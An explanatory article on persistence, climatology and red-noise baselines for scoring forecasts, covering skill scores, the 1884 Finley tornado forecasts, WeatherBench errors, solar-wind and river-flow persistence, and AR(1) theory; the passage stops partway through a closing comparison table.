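# Persistence and red-noise baselines for judging forecasts and simulations

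## Why a forecast needs a baseline

A persistence forecast predicts that the latest observed value will not change, for example that tomorrow's temperature will equal today's. A red-noise model treats each departure from the average as a fraction of the previous one plus a new random shock, so its forecasts drift back towards the average. Both take almost no effort to make. Meteorologists, climate scientists and economists use them as baselines for scoring more complex forecasts, and usually credit a model with skill only to the extent that it outperforms them.

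A forecast needs a baseline because it can be accurate and still worthless. In a settled climate, anyone who predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be the same as today's will be nearly right on most days, without knowing anything about the atmosphere. *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), gives the similar example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is of high quality but little value.

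### The tornado forecasts of 1884

The problem is about as old as forecast checking. In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, predicted twice a day whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the published results for 2,803 forecasts. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. On another 23 occasions a tornado came when he had predicted none. He correctly predicted no tornado the other 2,680 times, so 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts (96.6%) were right.

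Two months after Finley's paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal. A person who always predicted "no tornado", without looking at a weather map, would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Gilbert's remedy was to calculate how many hits luck alone would produce. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so 100 tornado predictions made at random would produce about 1.8 hits. Gilbert attributed only the hits above that number to "skill in inference", and Murphy credits him with introducing the word "skill" to the subject.

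Finley could still tell when a tornado was more likely. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado predictions and only 0.9% of his other predictions, roughly a thirtyfold difference. Someone who never predicts a tornado gets a higher percentage correct because that measure treats a false alarm and a missed tornado as equal mistakes, and Finley had 72 false alarms and only 28 hits. The verdict on Finley, as on any forecaster, therefore depends on both how we measure error and what we compare his forecasts with.

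### Accuracy and skill

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happened, and skill is accuracy relative to that of a stated baseline forecast. The US National Hurricane Center reports the two separately in its annual reviews. Its track error is the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions, and its skill figure is the percentage by which that error improves on a baseline's error.

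The distinction matters most when comparing forecasters who face different weather. Suppose one forecaster works on a tropical island and misses the next day's temperature by 1 °C on average, while another works on a continental plain and misses by 3 °C. The island forecaster is more accurate. But if repeating today's temperature also misses by 1 °C on the island, and by 6 °C on the plain, then only the second forecaster has done better than repetition. Murphy recounts that H. H. Clayton made the same complaint in 1891 about percentages of success, which run higher when the weather is settled than when it changes often. In 1889, Clayton had argued that forecasts have value only once they beat what anyone could get by stating "well known, or easily ascertained climatic facts".

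Comparing a forecast with a baseline keeps it from getting credit for an easy task. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for forecasters, describes the standard forecast, or baseline, as one that usually takes no effort or knowledge to prepare.

### The vocabulary

In the simplest case, a forecast is a single value for a future time, such as 13 °C at noon on Wednesday. The observation is the temperature measured then, say 10 °C. Lead time is the interval between issuing the forecast and the time it is for. If this forecast was issued at noon on Monday, its lead time is two days, or k = 2 in daily steps.

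Climatology is the long-run average or distribution for the place and time of year. If noon temperatures on 10 April in some town have averaged 14 °C over the past thirty years, the climatological forecast for next 10 April is 14 °C. Thirty years is the official convention. According to *It’s warmer than average. But what is average?*, the WMO now moves the thirty-year window forward every decade because greenhouse gases are changing the climate too fast for an older average to be useful.

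An anomaly is the departure of a value from climatology. If the town reaches 18 °C on 10 April, the anomaly is +4 °C. Anomalies are useful because they remove the effect of the season. A temperature of 18 °C is warm for April but may be cool for July.

Autocorrelation, ρ(k), is the correlation of a series with itself k steps later. Warm days tend to follow warm days, so daily temperature has a high ρ(1). An unusually warm day gives almost no information about the temperature two months later, so ρ(60) is close to zero.

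The three classic baselines are chance, climatology, and persistence. A chance forecast is drawn at random, with no connection to the outcome. A climatology forecast predicts that conditions will be average for the date. A persistence forecast predicts that the present condition will continue. The entry *persistence forecast* in the Glossary of Meteorology recommends it as a standard of comparison, especially at very short range, where autocorrelation is high.

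A comparison that the climatologist Wladimir Köppen published in 1893 shows what a forecast with no skill looks like. It used predictions for Hamburg from the summer of 1883, and Murphy reproduces the figures. When forecasters predicted warm weather a month ahead, cold weather followed 50% of the time; when they predicted cold weather, it followed 54% of the time. Cold weather was about as likely after either prediction, and Köppen classed these forecasts as pure chance. With daily forecasts, cold weather followed 8% of the "warm" predictions and 95% of the "cold" ones.

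### Measuring the error

*Forecast verification* uses ten days of temperature forecasts and observations from a 1989 survey by Stanski and colleagues, and assumes a climatological temperature of 14 °C. The table shows the last five days. The persistence row uses the previous day's observation as the forecast, so the forecast for day 6 is the 18 °C observed on day 5.

| Temperature (°C) | Day 6 | Day 7 | Day 8 | Day 9 | Day 10 |
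|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| Forecast | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Persistence | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 |
| Climatology | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Here fᵢ is the forecast on day i, oᵢ is the observation and N is the number of days. The forecast errors fᵢ − oᵢ are 3, 1, −2, −4 and −1 °C. There are several ways to summarize them in one number.

The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the signs and takes the average size of the miss:

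MAE = (1/N) Σ |fᵢ − oᵢ| = (3 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 1)/5 = 2.2 °C

The mean squared error (MSE) squares each miss before averaging:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)² = (9 + 1 + 4 + 16 + 1)/5 = 6.2 °C²

Squaring the errors makes large misses count for much more. The 4 °C miss on day 9 contributes over half of the sum of squared errors but little more than a third of the MAE. This suits a user for whom big errors are especially harmful, but *Forecast verification* warns that it may encourage forecasters to be cautious.

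The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, which brings the figure back to ordinary degrees:

RMSE = √MSE = √6.2 ≈ 2.5 °C

Correlation measures something different. It is a number between −1 and 1 for how closely the forecasts and observations rise and fall together along a straight line. With f̄ and ō as the averages of the forecasts and observations,

r = Σ (fᵢ − f̄)(oᵢ − ō) / √[ Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² × Σ (oᵢ − ō)² ]

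For these five days r is about 0.93. Correlation is unaffected by a constant error, which is its weakness as a measure of accuracy. Adding 10 °C to every forecast in the table leaves r unchanged but raises the MSE from 6.2 to 94.2. Correlation is also undefined for the climatology row, because that forecast never varies.

The MSE of the baselines is 25.2 for persistence and 45.2 for climatology. Most of persistence's error comes from the first two days, when the temperature fell by 8 °C and then rose by 6 °C. Climatology did well at first, then badly as the week turned much warmer than average.

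### The skill score

A skill score puts the comparison into one number. Its general form, which the American Meteorological Society's glossary gives under *Skill*, is

skill score = (score of the forecast − score of the baseline) / (perfect score − score of the baseline)

The denominator is all the improvement that was possible over the baseline, and the numerator is the improvement that the forecast achieved. The result is therefore a share of the possible gain. For an error measure such as the MSE, a perfect score is zero, and the formula shrinks to

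skill score = 1 − E(model)/E(baseline)

where E stands for the chosen error. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast with the same error as the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit. EUMeTrain puts the practical meaning of a negative score bluntly: one might as well use the standard forecast instead.

In the five-day sample, the forecast scores 1 − 6.2/25.2 ≈ 0.75 against persistence and 1 − 6.2/45.2 ≈ 0.86 against climatology. Its squared error is about three quarters smaller than that of persistence.

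The skill score depends on the error measure as well as the baseline. Persistence has an MAE of 4.4 °C in this sample, so the same forecast scores 1 − 2.2/4.4 = 0.50 on that measure. Both figures are correct, but "a skill of 0.75" means little until the author names the error measure and the baseline. Five days are also far too few for a real evaluation, because skill scores vary widely in small samples. Adding days 2 to 5 lowers the score against climatology from 0.86 to 0.77.

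### Which baseline to choose

Finley's tornado forecasts score respectably against one baseline and terribly against another, even when accuracy is measured the same way. Finley got 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts right. A forecaster who issued the same numbers of "tornado" and "no tornado" predictions at random would expect to get about 2,656 right. Against that baseline Finley's skill score is +0.36, a figure that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had in effect worked out by 1888. Always predicting "no tornado" would get 2,752 right, and against that baseline Finley's score is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86.

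An author who is free to pick a weak baseline can make almost any forecast look good. The usual safeguard is to use the most accurate naive method as the baseline, a convention that Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, describes as generally agreed. For the five-day temperature sample, the most accurate naive method is persistence, so 0.75 is the figure to quote.

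The average used as a climatological baseline should come from earlier years. Clayton objected in 1889 to taking it from the period under test. The five observed temperatures average 18.4 °C, well above the 14 °C average that could have been known beforehand, and a constant forecast of 18.4 °C would have had an MSE of only 25.8. Using this hindsight average as the baseline lowers the forecast's skill score from 0.86 to 0.76. Murphy agrees with Clayton because such a baseline gives forecasters no credit for recognising that the period would be unusual.

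No single naive method is the most accurate in every case. If the persistence forecasts in the sample had used the temperature from three days earlier instead of the day before, their MSE would have been 49.4, slightly worse than climatology's 45.2. Persistence tends to be the harder baseline to beat at short lead times and climatology at long ones, and the autocorrelation determines where the switch happens. More than thirty years before Murphy wrote in 1992, meteorologists had worked out exactly when each is more accurate and shown that a suitably weighted mix of the two is more accurate than either. Murphy was surprised that these results had so little effect on how forecasters chose their baselines, and he expected that using the mix as the baseline would lower the skill scores of many kinds of operational weather forecast.

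## The persistence forecast and its variants

*Forecast verification* describes persistence as implying "no change in condition", but the condition could be either the temperature or its anomaly. The town's noon temperature averages 14 °C on 10 April and reached 18 °C on that date this year. If its average for 10 July is 24 °C, a forecast that keeps the temperature constant gives 18 °C for 10 July, while one that keeps the anomaly of +4 °C constant gives 28 °C.

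### Keeping the value or the anomaly

The simplest variant repeats the latest value. If X(t) is the observation now, the forecast for k steps ahead is

F(t + k) = X(t)

The simplest persistence forecast repeats the latest observation, so it needs no other records. It suits lead times over which the average barely changes, such as a few days in midsummer. It also suits prices that have no fixed average to return to, which economists model as random walks.

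The second variant keeps the anomaly. The forecaster subtracts today's climatology from today's observation, then adds the difference to the climatology of the target date. With c(t) for the climatology of date t,

F(t + k) = c(t + k) + [X(t) − c(t)]

Anomaly persistence holds the departure from climatology fixed while the season advances as usual. For long-range forecasts, which run from 30 days to two years ahead, WMO's *Standardized Verification System for Long-Range Forecasts* permits only the anomaly to persist. Under the same rules, climatology is a persisting anomaly of zero. Barnston (2010) describes an operational use at the International Research Institute for Climate and Society. In one version of its shortest-lead forecasts, the institute added the previous month's sea-surface temperature anomaly to the climatology of the coming months, up to four months out.

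### How large the error is

The error of a persistence forecast follows from the autocorrelation alone, provided the anomalies are stationary, meaning that their average, variance and autocorrelation do not change over time. (A series with a trend breaks this condition.) Write x(t) for the anomaly, σ² for its variance and ⟨ ⟩ for an average over many forecasts. The forecast is x(t) and the outcome is x(t + k), so

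MSE = ⟨[x(t + k) − x(t)]²⟩
= ⟨x(t + k)²⟩ + ⟨x(t)²⟩ − 2⟨x(t + k) x(t)⟩
= σ² + σ² − 2σ²ρ(k)
= 2σ²(1 − ρ(k))

Climatology always forecasts an anomaly of zero, so its MSE is ⟨x(t + k)²⟩ = σ² at every lead time. Persistence has an MSE of 2σ²(1 − ρ(k)), so it is more accurate than climatology only while ρ(k) is above 0.5. Its skill score against climatology is 2ρ(k) − 1. An autocorrelation of 0.9 gives a skill score of 0.8, 0.5 gives zero, and 0.3 gives −0.4.

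At long lead times ρ(k) approaches zero and the mean squared error of persistence approaches 2σ², twice that of climatology. Climatology's error comes only from the outcome's departure from average. Persistence adds the starting value's departure, which by then is unrelated to the outcome. Fraedrich (2007), in *Forecasting*, also lists 2σ² as the error of a chance forecast, so a persistence forecast made far enough ahead is no better than a value drawn at random from the record. The RMSE therefore approaches a ceiling of √2, or about 1.41, times the normal variability, the same figure that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015) gives in its guidance.

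The formula applies to persisted anomalies. Repeating the raw value adds the square of the change in climatology, [c(t + k) − c(t)]², to the mean squared error. In the April-to-July example, this term is 100 °C², far more than the weather is likely to contribute.

The faster the autocorrelation decays, the sooner persistence becomes less accurate than climatology. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm (1994), in *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere*, worked this out for red noise, where ρ(k) = φᵏ. The two forecasts are equally accurate when φᵏ = 0.5, which gives k = ln 2 / ln(1/φ). With φ = 0.8, persistence is more accurate for 3.1 steps. With φ = 0.3, the limit is 0.6 of a step, so persistence is already less accurate one step ahead.

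These are averages over all starting points, and the starting point matters a good deal. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm also derived the error for a given initial anomaly x₀:

MSE = x₀²(1 − φᵏ)² + σ²(1 − φ²ᵏ)

The first term comes from assuming that the anomaly will not shrink, and it grows with the square of the initial anomaly. The second is the unpredictable error from shocks that arrive after the forecast is made. For φ = 0.8 and a lead of six steps, a persistence forecast that starts at the average has an MSE of 0.93σ². One that starts two standard deviations away has an MSE of 3.1σ², compared with 1.2σ² for climatology from the same start. Persistence therefore does worst after extreme conditions, when people may care most about the forecast.

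Despite this, Fraedrich calls persistence a fundamental reference, because only a forecast that beats it has skill in predicting change.

### The crossover in the real atmosphere

Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) published errors for persistence and climatology in *WeatherBench*, a standard test for machine-learning weather forecasts. They scored global forecasts for 2017 and 2018 against a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model. The persistence forecast repeated the whole initial weather map. They calculated climatology from 1979–2016 data, both as a single average and as a separate average for each of the 52 calendar weeks.

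| RMSE | Persistence, 3 days | Persistence, 5 days | Weekly climatology | Single average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa geopotential (m²/s²) | 936 | 1,033 | 816 | 1,075 |
| Temperature at 850 hPa (K) | 4.23 | 4.56 | 3.50 | 5.51 |
| Temperature at 2 m (K) | 3.00 | 3.27 | 3.19 | 6.07 |
| Six-hour rainfall (mm) | 3.23 | 3.24 | 2.32 | 2.36 |

The first row is for a quantity proportional to the height, about 5.5 km up, at which the air pressure falls to 500 hPa. This quantity shows the pattern of highs and lows. The second row is for the temperature about 1.5 km up. On these two main measures, weekly climatology becomes as accurate as persistence between one and two days ahead, and by day three it is clearly more accurate.

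The numbers fit the formula fairly well. For geopotential, √2 times the error of weekly climatology is about 1,150, and the persistence error reaches 90% of that by day five. The errors imply an autocorrelation of roughly 0.34 at three days and 0.20 at five. For rainfall, the same calculation gives only 0.03 at three days, so today's rain is almost no guide to rain three days from now. However, Rasp and colleagues warn that the rainfall data are of doubtful quality.

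Comparing persistence with a single whole-year average makes persistence look much better than it is. For geopotential and both temperatures, persistence beats this average even at five days, because the average is wrong in both summer and winter. A crossover time is therefore not very informative unless the climatology varies with the season.

The choice of baseline also affects how good a model looks. Rasp and colleagues trained a deliberately simple neural network as a starting point for others. Its geopotential error at five days was 757, which is 27% below the error of persistence but only 7% below that of weekly climatology.

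For temperature at 2 m, by contrast, persistence still has a smaller error than the weekly averages at three days and only a slightly larger one at five. One likely reason is the daily cycle. The weekly averages mix day and night, whereas a persistence forecast for exactly three days ahead happens to repeat the temperature from the same hour of the day.

### Repeating the last cycle

A forecaster can do the same thing on purpose. If a cycle lasts m steps, the forecast for any time within the next cycle is the value one cycle before it:

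F(t + k) = X(t + k − m)

This method uses the temperature at 3 p.m. today as the forecast for 3 p.m. tomorrow. Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Benchmark Forecasts*, the documentation of a US platform for evaluating solar power forecasts, includes a weekly version for net load, which is electricity demand minus the output of customers' own solar panels. This version sets next Sunday's net load equal to last Sunday's, since demand differs between Sundays and Mondays.

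Repeating the value from one cycle earlier removes a regular cycle without needing a climatology, which is useful when the record is short. However, the forecast relies on an older anomaly. With a daily cycle, a forecast for one hour ahead uses the anomaly from 23 hours ago. Its mean squared error (MSE) is 2σ²(1 − ρ(m)) however short the lead time, where σ² is the variance of the anomalies and ρ(m) is their autocorrelation over one cycle of length m. For weather, last year's season is usually a poor forecast. If one summer's anomaly has almost no correlation with the next, last summer's temperature has nearly twice the MSE of a long-run average. Repeating last year makes more sense for hotel bookings, whose general level may have moved far from its average of thirty years ago.

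### The solar wind's 27-day cycle

The solar wind, a stream of charged particles from the Sun, can repeat with the Sun's rotation, which takes 27.27 days as seen from the Earth. The Sun's outer atmosphere, the corona, sends out fast and slow streams, and when the corona changes slowly, the same streams sweep past the Earth on each rotation. Strong streams can disturb satellites and the upper atmosphere. In *A 27 day persistence model of near-Earth solar wind conditions*, Owens, Challen and colleagues (2013) tested the forecast that the solar wind will be the same as it was one rotation ago. They used hourly measurements from 1963 to 2012 and a delay of 27.125 days, close to the peak in the autocorrelation of wind speed.

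Persistence had a skill of 48% for solar wind speed, 37% for the magnetic field along the Sun–Earth line and 22% for particle density, measured against a baseline of random draws from the historical distribution. Its skill for wind speed was 58% when there were few sunspots and 40% when there were many, because an active corona changes a lot within one solar rotation.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. The random baseline has an error of 2σ², so the skill score is 1 − 2σ²(1 − ρ)/2σ², which equals ρ. A skill of 48% therefore means an autocorrelation of about 0.48, and by the 0.5 rule a constant forecast of the average speed would have done about as well. Owens and colleagues avoided a constant baseline because it never varies.

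The north–south part of the magnetic field, which matters most for magnetic storms, has almost no autocorrelation at any delay. Persistence still had a skill of 22% for it in quiet years. Owens and colleagues attribute this mostly to the baseline, which was drawn at random from all years and so varied more than the field did in quiet years.

They then used persistence to judge three physics-based models over 1995–2003. WSA estimates wind speed from the magnetic field of the corona, WSA-Enlil adds a simulation of the wind's travel to Earth, and CORHEL simulates both the corona and the wind. They calculated squared errors and also counted high-speed events, in which the wind stayed at least 100 km/s above its earlier speed for two days or more. The threat score is hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms.

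| | Skill in wind speed | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Threat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27-day persistence | 53% | 209 | 61 | 71 | 0.61 |
| WSA | 58% | 163 | 105 | 31 | 0.55 |
| WSA-Enlil | 52% | 110 | 156 | 20 | 0.39 |
| CORHEL | 33% | 146 | 122 | 34 | 0.48 |

Only WSA had a lower squared error than persistence, although the models forecast two to four days ahead and persistence forecast 27 days ahead. Persistence had the best threat score for events, but it also produced at least twice as many false alarms as any model. Many of these probably came from coronal mass ejections, which are sudden eruptions that do not recur. Persistence misses the eruption and then predicts a repeat 27 days later, as happened with a 900 km/s burst in December 2001.

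Owens and colleagues do not treat this as a final ranking, since they used early versions of the models. Their results also show how misleading squared error can be. WSA always forecast zero for the north–south magnetic field, and it scored 54% against the random baseline. By the formula, any constant forecast equal to the average should score about 50%, even though it would never warn of a storm.

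### Sunlight and moving rain

For solar power, the natural quantity to hold fixed is the clear-sky index, κ = y/c, where y is the sunlight measured at the ground and c is the sunlight that would arrive under a cloudless sky. Sunlight at the ground depends on the height of the Sun, which changes through the day and the year, and on clouds, which remove a share of it. The index is the share that remains, which makes it better suited to persistence than the raw value or the anomaly.

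Suppose a sensor measures 300 watts per square metre at 9 a.m., when a clear sky would give 500. The clear-sky index is the ratio of the two, 0.6. If a clear sky would give 800 at 11 a.m., holding the index constant gives a forecast of 0.6 × 800 = 480. Repeating the raw measurement would give 300, and the error would come mostly from leaving out the sun's climb between 9 and 11 a.m.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and forecast skill of solar irradiance over the contiguous United States*, do their calculations on the index and convert back to sunlight at the end, because errors in sunlight rise and fall with the daily and yearly cycles. If the index is stationary, the MSE in sunlight is approximately the MSE in the index times the average of c². For persistence, this is approximately 2σ²(1 − ρ(k)) times the average of c², where σ² and ρ are now the variance and autocorrelation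 of the index. The index is undefined at night, when c is zero. Liu and colleagues leave those hours as gaps, because joining one evening to the next morning would distort the autocorrelation. They found that the error of a baseline combining persistence with climatology grew quickly over the first six hours and levelled off within a day.

Persistence also works poorly for rain because rain moves. A shower 10 km wide that travels at 40 km/h passes over a house in 15 minutes, so a forecast that it will still be raining there quickly fails even if the shower itself does not change. Eulerian persistence keeps the rain fixed at each place on the map, while Lagrangian persistence keeps the pattern fixed but lets it drift. In *Predictability of precipitation as a function of scale from large-scale radar composites*, Germann and Zawadzki compare radar images to find how the rain is moving, then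 carry the latest image along that motion and compare the result with what the radar later observed.

Lagrangian persistence is the better choice when motion causes most of the change. It cannot predict the growth, decay or formation of showers, which limits how far ahead it has skill. Zawadzki (1994), in *Predictability of Precipitation Patterns*, applied it to 11 radar patterns and found that it lost all skill after 40 to 112 minutes, depending on the case.

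Germann summarizes this decay as a lifetime, the area under the curve of correlation against forecast time. If the correlation falls exponentially, it drops to about 0.37 after one lifetime. It drops to 0.5, where persistence stops beating a constant forecast of the average, after 69% of the lifetime.

### The averaging window and overlap

To make a persistence forecast for a whole month or season, forecasters must decide how much of the recent past to average. The WMO standard requires a period as long as the forecast period, ending just before the forecast is issued, so a three-month forecast persists the anomaly of the last three months. Solar Forecast Arbiter follows a similar rule, so a 15-minute forecast uses the latest 15 minutes of data, but it caps the window at one hour.

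Weekly averages vary more than monthly averages, so a weekly anomaly used to forecast the next month's average will usually be too large. When both averaging windows have the same length, the forecast and outcome have the same variance, and the mean squared error is still 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between the two averages.

A long window also includes old information, however. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm showed that averaging several past values with equal weight makes persistence worse at short lead times and better at long ones. For red noise with φ = 0.8, the latest value alone has an MSE of 0.40σ² one step ahead, and the average of the latest two has an MSE of 0.46σ². Six steps ahead, the figures are 1.48σ² and 1.43σ². Averaging reduces the size of the forecast anomaly, which helps at lead times long enough for most of the anomaly to fade. Averaging two values is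 better than using the latest alone only when ρ(k) < 0.5, and climatology is then better than either.

The window must not overlap the target period, or the forecast will include some of the data it is meant to predict. Even if monthly anomalies have no autocorrelation, the January–March average has a correlation of 2/3 with the February–April average because they share two months. Persistence then has an MSE of 0.67σ² and seems to beat climatology by a third, although it predicts nothing about April. Scoring a model forecast issued at the end of January against this baseline would be unfair to the model. If the forecast is issued at the end of March, both the model and the baseline may use February and March, but only April is left to predict.

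### River flow in Ireland

River flow can persist because the ground stores water. Rain sinks into permeable rock and soil and seeps out over weeks or months, so a low river tends to stay low. On steep, impermeable ground, rain runs straight off, and the effect of one storm is lost when the next arrives. Foran Quinn, Murphy and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking seasonal forecasting skill using river flow persistence in Irish catchments*, measured how much this storage helps forecasters in 46 river catchments, with records of 25 to 63 years.

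One persistence forecast for river flow starts with the average of the daily flows over a recent period. Taking logarithms keeps a few floods from dominating. Subtracting the long-run mean for that time of year and dividing by the standard deviation then gives a standardized anomaly, which is the forecast for the next period. Climatology's MSE is 1 on this scale, so the skill score of persistence is 2r − 1, where r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

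Persistence forecasts of the next month's river flow, based on the latest week, beat climatology in 58% of cases. That fell to 33% for the next two months and 23% for the next three. At one month ahead, persistence beat climatology in 87% of summer forecasts and 41% of winter ones. In summer, light rain often evaporates before reaching the river, and slowly released groundwater supplies most of the flow.

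The window mattered about as much as the target. With a one-month target, the average correlation was 0.52 when the forecast came from the latest week and 0.24 when it came from the latest three months. By the formula, the MSE rises from 0.96, which is slightly better than climatology, to 1.52, which is much worse. In early January, however, a full month worked better than a week in some mountainous catchments near the Atlantic, where flow in a single week is close to random and a longer average is steadier.

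Geology explained most of the differences between rivers, with an index of how much of a river's flow comes from storage accounting for 78% of the variation in skill. Persistence did best in the Midlands, where limestone holds large reserves of groundwater, and worst in the wet and poorly drained west and north. However, persistence failed to beat climatology most of the time in the wettest catchment in the sample, even though that catchment had above-average storage.

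Foran Quinn and colleagues also applied a more lenient test from an earlier study of British rivers. Under this test, a forecast was "usable" if its correlation with the outcome was statistically significant and above 0.23. For the month ahead, 69% of the Irish forecasts were usable, against 78% of the British ones. But a correlation of 0.23 gives a skill score of −0.54 against climatology. The present flow in such a river contains information about next month's flow, but carrying the whole anomaly forward overstates how much of it will remain. Damped persistence corrects this by shrinking the anomaly.

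## Red noise and the damped forecast it implies

To shrink an anomaly by the right amount, a forecaster needs to know how quickly anomalies fade. Red noise is the simplest model of this fading. A single number sets the rate, and the forecaster can estimate it from a record of past values.

### A fraction of the last anomaly plus a shock

Red noise makes each anomaly out of the one before:

x(t + 1) = φx(t) + z(t + 1)

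Here φ is a constant between 0 and 1, and z is a random shock that averages zero and is unrelated to earlier shocks or anomalies. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), because it regresses each value in the series only on the one before it.

Suppose φ = 0.8 and the anomaly starts at 2.00. A first shock of +0.30 makes the next anomaly 0.8 × 2.00 + 0.30 = 1.90. A second shock of −0.90 makes the one after that 0.8 × 1.90 − 0.90 = 0.62. The table continues for three more steps, and its last row shows the same series without shocks.

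| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | – | +0.30 | −0.90 | +0.50 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Anomaly | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.32 |
| Anomaly without shocks | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Without shocks, the anomaly shrinks by a fifth at every step. Shocks make it wander, but the pull towards zero remains and grows with the anomaly's size.

The autocorrelation follows from applying the rule k times:

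x(t + k) = φᵏx(t) + (what remains of the shocks that arrived after time t)

Multiply both sides by x(t) and average over many starting times. The later shocks have no connection with x(t), so their products with it average to zero, which leaves ⟨x(t + k)x(t)⟩ = φᵏσ². Dividing by the variance σ² gives

ρ(k) = φᵏ

With φ = 0.8, the autocorrelation is 0.80 after one step, 0.64 after two, 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten.

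Squaring the rule and averaging gives the variance. If s² is the variance of the shocks, then σ² = φ²σ² + s², so

σ² = s²/(1 − φ²)

With φ = 0.8, the anomalies have 2.8 times the variance of the shocks, because each anomaly retains part of many earlier shocks. The newest shock contributes 36% of the anomaly variance, and the previous anomaly, damped by φ, contributes the other 64%.

The memory time is the lead time at which the autocorrelation has dropped to 1/e, or about 0.37. Setting φᵏ = 1/e gives

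memory time = −1/ln φ

This is 0.8 steps for φ = 0.3, 4.5 for φ = 0.8 and 19.5 for φ = 0.95. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm instead use the sum of all the autocorrelations, which is 1/(1 − φ), or 5 steps for φ = 0.8. The two measures differ by about half a step.

A value of φ is meaningful only for a stated time step. A process with a daily φ of 0.8 has an autocorrelation of 0.8⁷ = 0.21 over a week and 0.99 over an hour.

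### Why the noise is "red"

A spectrum divides the variance of a series among oscillations of different frequencies f, measured in cycles per step. The fastest oscillation the data can show has f = 1/2, where the series alternates between high and low at every step.

The spectrum of red noise comes from turning the rule around: z(t + 1) = x(t + 1) − φx(t). Subtracting φ times the previous value from an oscillation of frequency f multiplies its variance by 1 + φ² − 2φ cos(2πf). The shocks have equal variance at every frequency, so the anomalies must have the spectrum

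S(f) = s²/[1 + φ² − 2φ cos(2πf)]

With φ = 0.8, this is 25s² for the slowest oscillations and 0.31s² for the fastest, a ratio of 81. Oscillations that take longer than ten steps account for 79% of the variance.

The name comes from light. White light mixes all visible frequencies, so engineers and physicists call a series with a flat spectrum white noise. Red light has the lowest visible frequencies, so a series in which slow oscillations dominate is called red noise. As Fraedrich notes, the spectrum of red noise falls with the square of the frequency for fast oscillations but levels off for oscillations much slower than the memory time, so red noise is indistinguishable from white noise over periods that long.

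### A slow ocean and fast weather

Climate records show this kind of spectrum, with more variance at lower frequencies. In the mid-1970s, many explanations relied on outside causes, such as changes in the Sun's activity, the Earth's orbit or volcanic dust. Others relied on feedbacks that could switch the climate from one state to another. Hasselmann (1976), in *Stochastic climate models*, found both unsatisfying. The links to outside causes were hard to see in the records without elaborate statistics, and the feedback models predicted sudden jumps, whereas the data showed a continuous range of slow and fast changes.

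Hasselmann's alternative needed no outside cause. The atmosphere changes within days, while the oceans, ice sheets and vegetation respond over months, years or longer, so these slower parts accumulate the effects of many unrelated changes in the weather. The same physics governs Brownian motion, in which a large particle drifts because many small ones strike it at random. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2021*, published when Hasselmann shared that prize, compares the climate to a dazed man who stumbles one way and then another as an untrained dog runs in all directions and tugs on its leash.

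Red noise requires negative feedback as well as an accumulation of random pushes. Without that feedback, the typical departure from the starting point would keep growing with the square root of time. Hasselmann concluded that climate scientists should look less for feedbacks that amplify small disturbances and more for the negative feedbacks that must be limiting the accumulated disturbances.

Frankignoul and Hasselmann (1977), in *Stochastic climate models, Part II*, applied the idea to the temperature of the sea surface. Write y for the temperature anomaly of the upper ocean, v(t) for the random heating and cooling by the weather, and λ for the rate at which an anomaly loses heat to its surroundings. Then

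dy/dt = v(t) − λy

Over a time step Δt, an undisturbed anomaly shrinks by the factor φ = e^(−λΔt). The ocean's memory time is 1/λ, so it depends on the damping and not on how long weather systems last.

As a rough estimate, windy weather that draws an extra 50 watts per square metre out of a 25 m layer of water cools the layer by about 0.2 °C in five days. If a new shock of that typical size arrives every five days and the memory time is three months, φ is about 0.95 per step, and the shocks build up to anomalies with a standard deviation of about 0.6 °C.

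Frankignoul and Hasselmann tested the idea with a simple computer model of a turbulent atmosphere over an ocean layer of the same depth. With no damping, the sea temperature typically drifted by 0.7 °C after a year, and its spectrum rose towards low frequencies as the theory required. Both this spectrum and that of the simulated heat exchange driving it were about ten times too low. In observations, the heat exchange had a nearly flat spectrum over periods from a few weeks to a few years, while the sea temperature had a red one. Other researchers had suggested that sea temperature anomalies last because they alter the weather in ways that reinforce them. The model reproduced the main features of the anomalies without this reinforcement.

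### White noise and the random walk

When φ = 0, only the shocks remain and the series is white noise. When φ = 1, the rule becomes x(t + 1) = x(t) + z(t + 1). This is a random walk, in which every shock has a permanent effect because nothing pulls the series back. Hasselmann's climate model without damping is an example.

| | White noise (φ = 0) | Red noise (φ = 0.8) | Random walk (φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
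| Long-run variance | s² | 2.8s² | Grows without limit |
| Best forecast | The average | The anomaly, shrunk | The latest value |
| Its squared error, 1 step ahead | s² | s² | s² |
| Its squared error, 3 steps ahead | s² | 2.0s² | 3s² |
| Its squared error, 10 steps ahead | s² | 2.7s² | 10s² |

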